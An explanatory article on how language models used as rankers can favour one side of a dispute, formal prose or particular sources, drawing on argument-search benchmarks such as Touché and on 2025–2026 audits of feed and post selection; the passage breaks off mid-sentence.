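# Viewpoint and style bias in language models that rank arguments for people

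## How a language model ranks arguments, and what bias means here

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Besides writing answers, they now choose and order what other people have written, including posts in a feed, news articles, web pages and arguments on a disputed question. A system that orders texts for a reader is called a ranker, and it can be biased. It may place one side of a dispute above the other, a famous newspaper above an unknown one, or polished prose above clumsy prose that makes the same point. This bias is harder to notice than an opinion a chatbot gives when asked, because the reader sees only other people's texts and usually doesn't know what was ranked lower.

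Take the question "Should bottled water be banned?" and four short arguments, made up for illustration:

- **A**, for a ban: "Most of these bottles become waste within minutes. Where tap water is safe, a ban stops that waste at its source."
- **B**, for a ban: "Households pay a high price for bottled water that is often no better than their tap water. A ban would save them money."
- **C**, against a ban: "When floods or burst pipes cut off the tap, bottled water may be the only safe supply. A ban would remove it when people need it most."
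- **D**, against a ban: "so the shop cant sell me water but it can sell me cola?? people will just buy the cola"

### From search to a ranked list

A collection of arguments may hold millions of texts, far too many for a language model to read at every request. A fast search method therefore first fetches a short list, here A to D. It compares the question with the stored texts, either by the words they share or by embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together). The language model then receives the four texts with an instruction, for example to rank them by how useful they are to someone making up their mind, and returns them in a new order. This second step is called reranking. Finally, the product cuts the list to fit the screen. If the model returned A, C, B, D and the page has room for two arguments, the reader sees A and C.

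The four texts are the pool, the full set of candidates from which the reranker selects. A search that matches words might miss a fifth argument about "single-use plastic" that never mentions water. Even the most even-handed reranker could not then select that argument, and a test of the reranker alone would not reveal that it was missing.

### Scoring, comparing and listing

The simplest way to rank arguments is to have the model score each one separately, then sort them by score. Four arguments need four requests, and D gets the same score whatever else is in the pool. However, the resulting ranking is coarse. If A and C both get 8 out of 10, their scores don't determine which should rank higher. Scoring each text separately also can't detect when two of them make the same point.

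Another way is to show the model two arguments and ask which is better. People find this easier than giving grades, and their answers are more consistent. The trouble is the number of pairs: n texts make n(n − 1)/2 of them, so four arguments need six comparisons and a hundred need 4,950. Something must also turn the wins and losses into a single order. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry rule, which gives each text i a positive strength s_i and sets the chance that i wins against j at

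P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Suppose a model compares three of the six pairs, twelve times each. A beats C in 8 of the 12 trials, so A is twice as strong as C. C beats D in 9 of 12, so C is three times as strong as D. B beats D in 8 of 12, so B is twice as strong as D. Only the ratios matter, so D's strength can be set to 1. That gives A a strength of 6, C 3 and B 2, and the ranking is A, C, B, D. The rule also predicts results for pairs the model hasn't compared. For example, A should beat D with a probability of 6/7, about 86%.

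The rule gives each text a single number, so it cannot represent a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also gives a text that never loses an infinite strength unless the analyst adds some correction. More important here, the strengths reflect whatever drove the choices. If a model picks A and B partly because they favour a ban, their strengths rise, and the formula cannot separate that effect from quality.

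Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, applied this method to 1,271 arguments from 20 debates, using twelve models whose weights anyone can download. For each pair of arguments, a model had to answer "A", "B" or "Tie" separately on logical quality (whether the premises support the conclusion), rhetorical quality (whether the argument would persuade its audience) and dialectical quality (whether it helps to resolve the disagreement). The researchers ran each comparison three times, took the majority answer and counted a tie as one win for each side. The human judgements they used as a reference cover 13,952 of the roughly 40,000 possible pairs within the debates.

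The best model, Llama-70B, agreed with the human judges only moderately. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means agreement at the level of chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.493, and the correlations between the model's argument strengths and the human ones were between 0.33 and 0.48. Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the human judgments. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so nobody knows how well two people would have agreed. The twelve models are also far weaker than the best of late 2026. Their answers differed across the three runs in fewer than 7.75% of cases, but this consistency isn't evidence of fairness, since a model that always picks the more formal text would also be consistent.

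The remaining way is to put the whole list into one prompt and ask for an order, or for the best few. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) used this method with posts from Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit. It gave a model 100 posts at a time and asked for a top ten, repeating the draw 100 times for each of 54 combinations of model, platform and instruction. One request replaces thousands of comparisons, and the model can take account of how the texts relate, for instance by leaving out a near-duplicate. However, a long prompt may lead to position bias, a ranker's tendency to favour texts because of their place in its input. Position bias can also affect paired comparisons, where the standard precaution is to ask twice with the order swapped.

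### Terms for describing a ranking

A text's stance is the side it takes on the stated question: for, against or neither. A and B are for the ban, and C and D are against it. Political leaning, by contrast, is where an author, outlet or text falls on a left-right scale. A conservative angler who wants the ban to protect the local river has a right-wing leaning but takes a stance that many people would expect from the left.

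Style is how someone writes an argument, apart from its content, and includes length, tone, confidence and fluency. Register is the level of formality, and it includes dialect and the phrasing of non-native speakers. D differs from the other three in register, but that doesn't make its point about cola any worse. A source label is the outlet, author or nationality named beside a text.

Exposure is the share of reader attention that a text or a side is expected to get from its position or positions in the list. Suppose texts A and B argue for a ban, C and D argue against it, and the four positions draw 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of attention. The order A, B, C, D then gives the case for the ban 70 percent and the case against it 30 percent. The order A, C, D, B gives each side 50 percent.

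Search engineers mostly judge rankings by another number, nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a ranking puts relevant texts near the top. Judges grade each text for relevance. The formula adds up the grades, discounting those of texts further down, and divides the total by the highest total any order could reach. If the judges find A, B, C and D equally relevant, all 24 possible orders score a perfect 1, including the lopsided one. Argument-search benchmarks that rely on nDCG can therefore give a high score to a ranking with any balance between the sides.

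### Three meanings of bias

Researchers use the word "bias" for at least three things, and a ranker can be innocent of one and guilty of another.

One meaning of bias is a systematic difference between the selection and the pool. Pagan and colleagues use the word this way when they compare the selected posts with the 100 available. For groups of texts, the natural measure is over-representation, which is a group's share of the selection minus its share of the pool, in percentage points. Half of the texts in the bottled-water pool support a ban. If the reader gets A and B, which both support it, that side is over-represented by 50 points.

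In a second sense, a model is biased if it treats the two texts in a matched pair differently, where a matched pair is two versions of a text that differ in only one feature. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed models two news stories with the same content attributed to different outlets and asked which met higher journalistic standards, controlling for the order of the stories. A model that judged by content alone would treat the outlets equally. To test for bias about register, one could pair D with "If shops may not sell water, customers will buy soft drinks instead." Stance is harder to isolate, because reversing a conclusion usually means changing the reasons as well.

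The third is departure from an outside standard of fairness. Someone might hold that both sides deserve equal exposure, that exposure should follow the weight of expert opinion, or that the soundest argument should come first whichever side it supports. These standards conflict, and a measurement can show only how far a ranking departs from the standard its user has chosen.

The four arguments are enough to distinguish the three. Suppose a ranker returns A, C, B, D and the page shows the first two. Each side has one place, which matches its share of the pool, so the departure by stance is zero. Now suppose we replace D with its formal version and the ranker returns A, D, C, B. Stance is still balanced, so a test that compares stance on the page with stance in the pool would pass the ranker both times, even though it moved D from last place to second for its register alone.

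Conversely, a ranker can pass the matched-pair tests and still over-represent one side by 50 points. It might put arguments about everyday household costs and waste first, and so choose A and B, and do the same with D in formal prose or with any source label attached. Pagan and colleagues found something close to this. Their models received only the text of each post, with no information about authors. In the Twitter/X data, 43.4% of the pool came from authors classed as right-leaning and 17.9% from authors classed as left-leaning, yet the selections over-represented left-leaning authors. When the researchers trained a separate program to predict which posts a model would select, the author's leaning contributed almost nothing to the predictions, while the post's polarisation, topic and toxicity contributed most. They conclude that the political skew came from content that correlates with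 leaning. Whether that counts as political bias depends on which of the three meanings is used.

A page can also represent both sides in proportion and still give them unequal exposure. If it shows all four arguments in the order A, B, C, D, over-representation is zero because nothing has been left out, but attention still splits 70 to 30. When the pool is uneven, no ranker can both give the two sides equal places and mirror the pool. For example, if the pool has three texts for a ban and one against, a page that shows one of each under-represents the side for the ban by 25 points.

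### Language models as rankers in 2026

The largest case researchers cite is X, formerly Twitter. In October 2025 its owner, Elon Musk, announced that Grok, his AI company's language model, would take over all of the platform's ranking and process over 100 million posts a day. According to Pagan and colleagues, by November Grok was ranking both the "For You" feed and the feed of accounts a user follows.

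The code for "For You" ranks posts by predicting how the viewer will react to them, rather than by having a chatbot read and sort them. In the notes to its May 2026 release, X (2026) describes a pipeline that gathers recent posts from followed accounts and likely matches from elsewhere, drops duplicates and blocked authors, scores and sorts the remaining posts, and filters again for spam and violence. The scoring model uses the architecture of Grok-1, an early Grok model, and the viewer's history of likes, replies and shares. For each post, it predicts the probability of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, muting the author and reporting the post. The score is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight that is positive for a like and negative for a mute. Candidate posts cannot influence one another at this step, so the model scores one text at a time, and a later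 step adjusts for authors who appear repeatedly. According to the January documentation of the scoring model by X (2026), users, posts and authors are represented by embeddings that the system looks up by hashed identifiers. Argument C would rise in a feed because the viewer is likely to react to it, and the scoring model is never instructed to judge whether the argument is good.

So experiments in which a chatbot picks posts from a prompt, including those of Pagan and colleagues, do not measure X's feed, even though X is their leading example. Judgements about a post's content can still affect the feed indirectly. The May release includes a separate service, Grox, that sorts posts by category and checks them for spam and rule violations. In *X AI Algorithm Update*, a user's reading of the code from December 2026, Mick reports that labels applied by Grok may now stop a post that fishes for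 replies from earning points for them. Mick could not confirm that the rule was live, because one switch is missing from the public code.

Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reported in August 2026 that X had released its core ranking code, its filters for problematic content, and "Under the Hood", a tool that lets regular posters download data on how the ranking treated them. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, lists the code on its GitHub page as the algorithm powering "For You", with an update in September. In October, Musk said that models were in development to better predict how long people view content and whether they finish reading it, with uncertain effects on what people see, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

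Open code is of limited help in finding bias. Wiedemann points out in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions openly revealed preferences for Musk's own posts, whereas a trained model now controls the selection. A preference that a model has learned from users' behaviour isn't written in any line of code, so outsiders can find it only by testing which inputs produce which outputs.

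Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, uses a language model differently. Its app Attie, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, builds a feed from a description in ordinary words. The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026) reported that the app was open by invitation only, with a waiting list, at its launch in March 2026. Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an AI assistant* quotes Jay Graber, who leads the project, as writing that "the coding agent builds the feed you described". This wording suggests that Claude writes the rules for selecting posts, but it may not read and rank each post itself. Bias could then arise when Claude turns the description into rules. If someone asks for "sensible posts about bottled water", the model has to decide what counts as "sensible", and the resulting rule applies every time the feed refreshes.

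Chatbots that search the web are the closest match to a ranker that is given the texts in its prompt. They fetch pages, select a few, and summarise or link to them, so a page left out gets no exposure. Khan and colleagues studied this kind of selection in twelve models from six providers, and also asked the models which sources they preferred. The stated preferences matched the observed choices well for some models and sets of sources and badly for others. GPT-4.1-Mini, for example, appeared to favour outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when it chose between articles. Khan and colleagues conclude that finding out what a model will select requires testing it under conditions close to its actual use.

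## What argument-search benchmarks reward

Public benchmarks for argument search are older than the use of language models as rankers, and researchers still use them to evaluate new rankers. Every system gets the same questions and the same pool of texts, and people grade the texts it returns. A high score means that a ranker matched the graders' idea of a good result, so it matters what the graders looked for and what nobody measured.

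### The Touché task

The main benchmark comes from Touché, a yearly research competition on argumentation. *Overview of Touché 2020* (Bondarenko, Fröbe and colleagues, 2020) describes the first edition. The organisers wrote 50 search scenarios, choosing the issues with the most user-written arguments on debate sites. Teams searched the collection behind args.me, a search engine for arguments. The collection came mainly from four debate sites, including debate.org and idebate.org. Each text has a conclusion, which serves as its title, and a body with reasons for or against it. Later studies of neural search use a copy with 49 questions (such as "Should bottled water be banned?"), 382,545 arguments and 2,214 human judgements.

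The judges could not read all 382,545 texts for each question, so they graded only those that a competing system had ranked in its top five. The official score was nDCG over each system's first five results.

According to Touché's *Argument Retrieval for Controversial Questions 2020*, the task page for teams, judges would label each text for relevance and "well-writtenness". They were to prefer formal language to informal, look for proper sentences that were easy to read, and mark texts down for profanity and typos. Argument D from the bottled-water pool, with its "cant" and doubled question mark, would do badly on these criteria. Bondarenko and colleagues describe the official score as based on the relevance labels, so the writing labels may not have affected it directly. But the same judges gave both labels, and a team that relied on the task page had good reason to favour formal prose.

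The score did not measure balance between the sides, and the instructions for some questions excluded one side. For "Is climate change real?", the example question on the task page, they accept only arguments that it is real or that attack the claim that it is a hoax, so a perfect ranking has to be one-sided. For another question, whether human activity is the main cause of climate change, the instructions accept good reasons on either side but exclude texts that deny climate change altogether.

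### Why word matching won

Few teams beat simple word matching. On the newer version of the collection, the winner scored 0.808 and the organisers' word-matching baseline scored 0.756. Neural retrievers, which compare embeddings or other learned representations of question and text, later did worse than word matching. Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval*. The retrievers they tested are a generation older than today's chatbots, so the scores are dated, but the reasons behind them still apply to anyone who reads a benchmark.

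The baseline was BM25, a formula that rates a text by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight and correcting for the text's length. BM25 scored 0.367 over the first ten results, higher than every neural retriever tested, although neural retrievers beat it on most other search tests.

Thakur and colleagues examined the results of neural retrievers. For "Should social security be privatized?", the retriever DRAGON+ ranked first a text whose title nearly repeated the question and whose body was just the word "Pass", presumably from a debater who skipped a turn. They suspect that the embedding of such a text is close to the question's because the text contains little besides the question's own words. A real argument under the same title has an embedding of the same size, which must also represent hundreds of other words.

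One test isolated length by appending copies of a text to itself and checking whether its score fell. The longer version makes the same points, so the two versions are close to a matched pair for length. BM25 scored the longer version at least as high as the original in 99.6% of cases. TAS-B did so in 35.2%, the lowest rate among the retrievers.

To repair the data, they first dropped the titles and removed all texts with bodies under 20 words, about a fifth of the collection. The benchmark also treats ungraded texts as non-relevant, and between 60% and 78% of each retriever's top ten had no grade. To fill these gaps, annotators with debating experience then graded 1,064 more pairs of question and text, and found over 78% of them relevant.

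| Retriever | Top-ten results that were under 20 words and non-relevant or ungraded | nDCG, original data | nDCG, short texts removed | nDCG, missing judgements added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.8% | 0.367 | 0.467 | 0.785 |
| CITADEL+ | 4.5% | 0.339 | 0.362 | 0.703 |
| SPLADEv2 | 14.6% | 0.272 | 0.326 | 0.679 |
| DRAGON+ | 26.5% | 0.249 | 0.340 | 0.718 |
| Contriever | 35.9% | 0.205 | 0.303 | 0.650 |
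| TAS-B | 51.6% | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.682 |

In the original data, retrievers that returned more short texts always scored lower. The repairs cut TAS-B's gap to BM25 from 20.5 points to 10.3, where a point is 0.01 of nDCG. CITADEL+, which had returned few short texts, fell further behind BM25, from 2.8 points to 8.2. Short texts and missing grades therefore explain much of the gap for the worst retrievers but little of it for the others.

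Thakur and colleagues attribute BM25's remaining lead mainly to how it handles length. The neural retrievers also read at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text, which cuts off many long arguments. When summaries written by GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, replaced the graded arguments, DRAGON+ and CITADEL+ improved and BM25 got worse. The summaries changed the wording as well as the length, so this result doesn't show which of the two caused the shift.

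A low score on the original data was a poor measure of how well a retriever could tell good arguments from bad ones. TAS-B scored low mostly because it returned very short texts that were hardly arguments. This weakness would be much harder to spot on MS MARCO, the collection many of these retrievers were trained on, because very short texts are rare there.

A ranker's bias toward long texts could go unnoticed on Touché in the same way. BM25's top results averaged more than 600 words, close to the length of the texts that judges marked relevant, while those of the neural retrievers averaged under 350. Long arguments on debate sites may really be better, or the judges may have given credit for length. The grades don't show which explanation is right, and a ranker that simply favoured length would score higher in either case. Thakur and colleagues suggest that future work could instruct models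 to favour longer, high-quality arguments. That might raise the score, but it would also make the ranker place good two-sentence arguments lower.

Even the cleaning rule can leave one side of a debate with fewer arguments. It worked well as a rough filter, since 382 of the 429 graded texts it removed were non-relevant. But it would also delete argument D for being only 19 words long, leaving the bottled-water pool with two arguments for the ban and one against, instead of two on each side.

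### Balance in the Touché results

The organisers kept the teams' rankings, so others could later check whether they were fair to each side, which the competition had not scored. In *Evaluating Fairness in Argument Retrieval*, Pathiyan Cherumanal, Spina and colleagues (2021) checked 21 rankings from the 2020 task. They compared each side's share of the top result, the top two, and so on up to the top five with its share of all the arguments judged relevant, giving higher positions more weight. The more these shares differed, the less fair they considered the ranking. They measured the difference with three formulas because none is standard.

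Relevance and fairness were only weakly correlated. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlations between nDCG, the relevance score, and the three unfairness measures were −0.08, −0.27 and −0.26, and none was statistically significant. These correlations mean that in 77 to 97 of the 210 possible pairs of the 21 systems, depending on the unfairness measure, the system with the better relevance score was less fair. Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues conclude that the most effective systems are not necessarily the fairest or the most diverse.

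The correlations were weak, but if anything, more relevant rankings were slightly fairer, so the result doesn't support the idea that a system must sacrifice relevance to be balanced. The top three systems also kept their places when the researchers ranked all 21 by a score that combined diversity with one of the fairness measures. A team that chose a system by nDCG alone would have needed luck to get a balanced one.

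The fairness scores in this study depend on the relevance grades. If the organisers' instructions for a question count only one side as relevant, that side makes up the whole reference group, and a list containing only that side scores as perfectly fair.

### Tests since 2020

Thakur and colleagues tested only the first step of search, not rerankers. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) tests rerankers on several collections, including Touché. Three that score texts one at a time, RankT5, MonoT5 and bge-reranker-large, reached 0.393, 0.383 and 0.356 on Touché. These scores are close to BM25's 0.367 on the unrepaired data, but they can't be safely compared with it because a reranker's score depends on the short list it receives. All three did far better on a collection of scientific papers about Covid, scoring 0.74 or higher. If the Touché grades had the same gaps as before, missing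 judgements account for part of that difference.

Word matching doesn't score best on every benchmark. In a 2024 competition on German, French and Italian arguments from a Swiss voting-advice site, the word-matching method BM25 scored 0.195. The system described in *Sövereign at PerpectiveArg2024* (Günzler, Sevgili and colleagues, 2024) came second with 0.632. It combined similarity scores with relevance scores from Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The mix of languages probably explains much of the gap, since an Italian question shares few words with a French argument.

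Günzler and colleagues also gave the model 50 arguments in one prompt and asked it to order them by relevance. It hardly ever returned all 50, and the researchers treated the missing ones as irrelevant and ranked them last. An argument could therefore lose nearly all its exposure because the model left its number out of the list. Unlike Touché in 2020, this competition scored diversity as well as relevance. The data also included stance labels, but the team didn't use them.

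Touché has moved away from ranking. The 2021 edition still ranked arguments, and added 50 questions and 3,711 judgements of relevance and quality, according to slides by Touché (2021). By 2025 the competition included a task in which a system debates an opponent. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) explains that the system finds supporting arguments and writes a reply that defends its own last point or attacks the opponent's. The task also includes evaluating such replies for quantity, quality, relation and manner, four standards of good conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice. The system retrieves arguments to support one side of the debate, so balance is not the aim. *Overview of Touché 2026* (2026) lists three new tasks, on detecting fallacies, extracting claims about causes and identifying arguments in context. None of them involves ranking arguments from both sides of a question for a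 reader.

### Language models as judges of arguments

A language model that ranks arguments by quality has to judge how good they are as well as find texts on the right subject. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of this skill. It tests eleven models on 46 tasks from 33 existing datasets. Nine of the tasks concern quality, such as choosing the better of two arguments or rating one as low, medium or high. The researchers scored these with macro F1, which combines false alarms and misses into a score for each possible answer and then averages those scores, with 1 being perfect.

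Judging argument quality was the hardest skill. GPT-4.1 did best, scoring 0.477 after seeing four examples, compared with 0.664 on tasks about perspective, which include recognising a text's stance. Larger models also gained less on quality than on other skills. Moving from the small to the large model in a family changed the quality score by −0.025 to 0.062, while scores on tasks such as finding the premises in a text rose by 0.037 to 0.102. GPT-4.1 is several generations old, so these scores are out of date. The pattern may last longer, because a larger model can't do much about a dataset in which the "right" answer was one group's opinion.

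Ajjour and colleagues also read Mistral-22B's errors and found that it tended to give positive answers, such as "better" rather than "worse", especially when comparing two arguments. A ranker with this habit favours whichever argument the question asks about.

Ocampo and colleagues found a similar problem when they had twelve models compare pairs of arguments. Two of the models, Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B, chose the second argument too often. With a plain prompt, Mistral-22B matched the human choice in 42.9% of comparisons, above the one-third expected from picking at random among the three possible answers. But the ranking built from its choices had a correlation of −0.09 with the human ranking, no better than chance.

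The best model in that study, Llama-70B, matched the human choice in 52.9% of comparisons. Random answers matched in 35.8%, and always answering "A" matched in about 47%, so Llama-70B beat a rule that ignores the texts by about six points. The kappa of 0.493 that Ocampo and colleagues report for Llama-70B also makes the model look better than it is. Random and constant answers both score about 0 on the usual definition of kappa, but in their results random answers score 0.286 and always answering "A" scores 0.41 to 0.44. A score of 0 on their scale therefore doesn't mean chance-level agreement. A rough correction that takes random answering as the chance level gives (0.529 − 0.358) / (1 − 0.358), or about 0.27.

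The rankings are better evidence that the model picked up something real. Llama-70B's order had a rank correlation of 0.477 with the human one (1 would mean the same order), compared with 0.121 for the constant answer. Surprisingly, the correlation between Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, a model from another company, was 0.82, far higher than either model's correlation with people. Both models may have detected the same merits, with noise in the human data lowering their correlation with people, or they may share a preference that people lack, for instance for fluent prose. Ocampo and colleagues warn that a model might mistake confident phrasing for logical strength. Distinguishing between these explanations requires texts that differ only in style.

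These results are also less independent of Touché than they seem. The arguments and the human choices come from *Webis-ArgQuality-20*, by Gienapp, Stein and colleagues, who took the texts from args.me. Both tests mainly measure performance on short, informal exchanges from English-language debate sites.

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) used a formula as its standard instead of a human ranking. It took 19 debates from Debatepedia and the three acts of the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men*, in which earlier researchers had marked which arguments attack or support each other. The formula starts every argument at a strength of 0.5, then raises it for each supporting argument and lowers it for each attacking one, by an amount that depends on the strength of that supporter or attacker. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, saw only the list of arguments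 and had to rank them.

With a plain prompt, the average correlation with the formula's ranking on the Debatepedia debates was 0.11. Adding three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.46. With the plain prompt, the correlation was highest for the shortest quarter of the arguments (0.42) and lowest for the second-longest quarter (0.11). It also varied with an argument's place in the debate, from 0.31 in the second quarter to −0.04 in the third. With the worked examples, the differences by length almost disappeared, but those by position remained. When the researchers shuffled the debates while keeping every attack and support link, Llama 3 70B, the only model they tested this way, mostly did worse.

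These differences in accuracy show that the models ranked short or early arguments more reliably than others, but not that they ranked them higher. The formula is also a debatable standard. It ignores an argument's content, so a foolish point keeps its strength if nobody attacks it, while a sound one that drew three replies may lose most of its strength. A model that ranked by content could therefore depart from the formula and be right. Sanayei and colleagues cite earlier work in which the principles behind the formula fitted human judgement, but they did not ask people to rank these debates.

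### How much agreement with people can prove

Human rankings also have a weakness, because people disagree about arguments. When Thakur and colleagues had several annotators grade the same texts for relevance, agreement reached a kappa of just 0.31, and only after the researchers corrected one annotator's mistakes. The annotators had debating experience and followed written guidelines, and relevance is easier to judge than quality. The researchers attribute the low agreement to the subject, since the grades depend on annotators' preferences and beliefs.

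Disagreement between judges limits how high a model can score. Suppose most people prefer one argument in each pair, and any single judge picks it 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two judges then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. A model that always picked the majority's choice would match a single judge on only 80% of pairs, and a model that matched a judge on 68% would do as well as another person. The limit that applies to Llama-70B's score of 52.9% is unknown because each pair had only one judge.

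More judges would reduce the noise, but they would not remove a preference that the judges share. If most of them like formal prose, or already support a ban on bottled water, a model will agree with them more often if it ranks formal or pro-ban arguments higher. A high score then reflects the judges' shared preference as well as any skill they had.

An agreement rate also doesn't measure whether a model's disagreements with the judges favor one side. In a set of 100 pairs, each with one argument for a ban and one against, the judges might prefer each side 50 times, and a model might agree with them on 80 pairs. If the 20 disagreements split evenly, the model also prefers each side 50 times. If the model chose the argument for the ban in all 20, it prefers that side 70 times and the other 30. The agreement rate is 80% in both cases, and only a count by stance would reveal the difference.

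## Preferences for one side of a dispute

Pagan and colleagues made a count of this kind for social media posts, grouping them by the author's political leaning because they had no labels for each post's stance. Their result is the most direct evidence available that language models favour one political camp when selecting other people's writing. It is less clear whether the models also favour that camp's arguments.

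### What three models chose

The models were GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in versions from December 2025 and January 2026. Each request opened with one of six instructions, followed by 100 numbered posts. The simplest instruction was "Rank these posts". The other five asked for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, draw the most likes and comments, inform people, or provoke debate. The study ran 100 draws for each of the 54 combinations, which produced 5,400 rankings. The models picked 54,000 posts in total. The paper's headline figure of 540,000 selections counts all the posts in the prompts.

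Left-leaning authors wrote 17.9% of the Twitter/X pool but about 26.9% of the selections, averaged over models and instructions. The share from right-leaning authors fell from 43.4% of the pool to about 39.2% of the selections, and the share from authors of unknown leaning fell by 5.0 percentage points. Pagan and colleagues write that the models "systematically invert" the platform's political composition, but their averages don't support this, because right-leaning authors still had a larger share of the selections than left-leaning authors.

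When a model picks ten posts from 100, the average post has a 10% chance of selection. On these figures, a post by a left-leaning author had about a 15% chance, and a post by a right-leaning author had about a 9% chance.

The instruction made a large difference. When told to pick posts that would provoke debate, the three models over-represented left-leaning authors by 16.7 points (15.5 to 18.4 across models). "Rank these posts" produced a skew of 14.4 points, and asking for posts likely to go viral produced almost none (−0.1). Right-leaning authors lost most when the models were told to pick informative posts (12.4 points) or generally interesting ones (10.5), and they gained 3.6 points when the models were told to pick for engagement.

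The main text of the paper gives the largest of these shifts as "+0.167 pp", which would be a sixth of one percentage point. This must be an error, because the appendix defines the measure as one proportion minus another, so 0.167 means 16.7 points. The six shifts also average 9.0 points, which would be impossible if the largest were 0.167 of a point.

The prompt told the models to "Rank these posts", an instruction a developer might well choose to stay neutral. It asked for an order "from most to least relevant" without giving a question for the posts to be relevant to, so the models had to supply their own criterion. They favored posts about news and social issues, which made up 41.2% of the Twitter/X pool and 76.6% of the selections. Posts about daily life made up 29.1% of the pool and 5.5% of the selections.

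The published averages imply that under "Rank these posts", right-leaning authors lost at most about 6 points, while left-leaning authors gained 14.4. At least 8 of those 14.4 points must have come from other authors, nearly all of whom had no identifiable leaning. The added posts by left-leaning authors therefore largely replaced posts by these authors rather than posts by right-leaning ones.

### Polarised, negative and toxic posts

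Pagan and colleagues present a preference for polarised posts as their strongest finding. A program scored each post's polarisation from 0 to 1. The selected posts scored higher than the pool by 0.231 on average when the instruction asked for debate, and by 0.208 when it was "Rank these posts". According to the abstract, the increase appeared in all configurations, but the detailed results include a few small decreases.

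It is doubtful that the score measures polarisation. The researchers say they used the same language model, one trained to classify tweets, to score polarisation and to sort posts by topic. On every platform, the average score nearly equals the share of posts about news and social issues, and the two rise by almost the same amount among the selected posts. The last two columns below are averages over all models and instructions.

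| Platform | Average polarisation score in the pool | News and social issues in the pool | Rise in score among selected posts | Rise in news share among selected posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter/X | 0.45 | 44.6% | 0.199 | 18.5 points |
| Bluesky | 0.80 | 77.5% | 0.095 | 10.0 points |
| Reddit | 0.82 | 82.3% | 0.103 | 11.4 points |

The polarisation score matches the share of news more closely than a measure of divisiveness should, most likely because it mostly measures whether a post is about public affairs. A calm report about a burst water main would then count as polarised. The models' preference for news over daily life is well supported, but a separate preference for divisive posts is not.

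Other programs scored the posts for toxicity and sentiment, and whether the models selected posts with higher or lower scores depended on the instruction. When the models were told to select for engagement, the selected posts were more toxic than the pool by 0.138 for Claude, 0.120 for Gemini and 0.028 for GPT-4o Mini, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shifts for Claude and Gemini are large, because the average toxicity of the pools was only 0.08 to 0.19. When told to select informative posts, all three models chose less toxic ones. The average shift in toxicity over all instructions was close to zero, so the models had no general preference for toxic posts.

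Sentiment followed a similar pattern. Claude and Gemini chose clearly more negative posts when asked for engagement, and GPT-4o Mini chose slightly more negative ones. The models chose slightly more positive posts when asked for informative or generally interesting ones. A company that tells similar models to maximise engagement should expect them to choose more negative posts.

### From the author's leaning to the post's viewpoint

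The labels in this study describe authors, so they are only indirect evidence about the viewpoints in the selected posts.

The labels are also uncertain. Two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral v0.2, read each author's profile and at least some of their posts, and the researchers accepted a label only if both models gave it. The two models agreed on a leaning for 63% of 279 authors, or about 177 people. If left-leaning authors posted about as often as everyone else, there were only around 50 of them. A few busy accounts could have had a large effect. The results agreed across ranking models and instructions, but that doesn't remove this problem, because every ranking used the same random draws from the same 5,000 posts.

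The researchers also cut every post at 200 characters. If a post started by quoting an opponent, the cut may have removed the author's conclusion and left the ranker with only the opposing view.

The two camps may also write about different things. If left-leaning authors wrote more about news, a model that ranked posts only by topic would over-represent them. The published figures allow a rough check. Under the prompt "Rank these posts", a Twitter/X post about news or social issues had about an 18.6% chance of selection, any other post about 4%, and a post by a left-leaning author about 18%. For topic alone to produce the 18% rate, roughly 96% of left-leaning authors' posts would have to be about news and social issues, compared with 41% of the whole pool.

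That could happen with a small group of dedicated political accounts, but it seems unlikely. Something else probably contributed, such as the particular news stories, tone, more formal vocabulary or the viewpoint itself. The study cannot separate these.

Another possible explanation is that the models were trying to include a range of views rather than favouring the left. The pool had more than twice as many posts by right-leaning authors as by left-leaning ones, so a model seeking variety would raise the left's share. The result when the instruction asked for debate fits this explanation fairly well: left-leaning authors rose to 34.6% of the selections and right-leaning authors stayed at 37% or more, which is much closer to equal shares than the pool was. Repeating the experiment with a mostly left-leaning pool would distinguish the two explanations, because right-leaning authors would gain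 if the models were seeking variety, and left-leaning authors would gain again if the models favoured the left. Only the Twitter/X data had political labels, so the researchers had no second pool to compare.

### Newer models and the viewer's own politics

All three models are now well behind the best available. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) is a newer audit that includes GPT-5.6 Sol, the open model Qwen3.8 and the older GPT-4o-mini. It addresses a different question, because the models ranked videos for a particular viewer. They received summaries of the last ten videos a person had watched and of the 30 that YouTube suggested next, then ranked the suggestions. The data cover 9,848 viewing sessions by 97 American adults. Few of the sessions were left-leaning, so the main results concern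 viewers with right-leaning histories.

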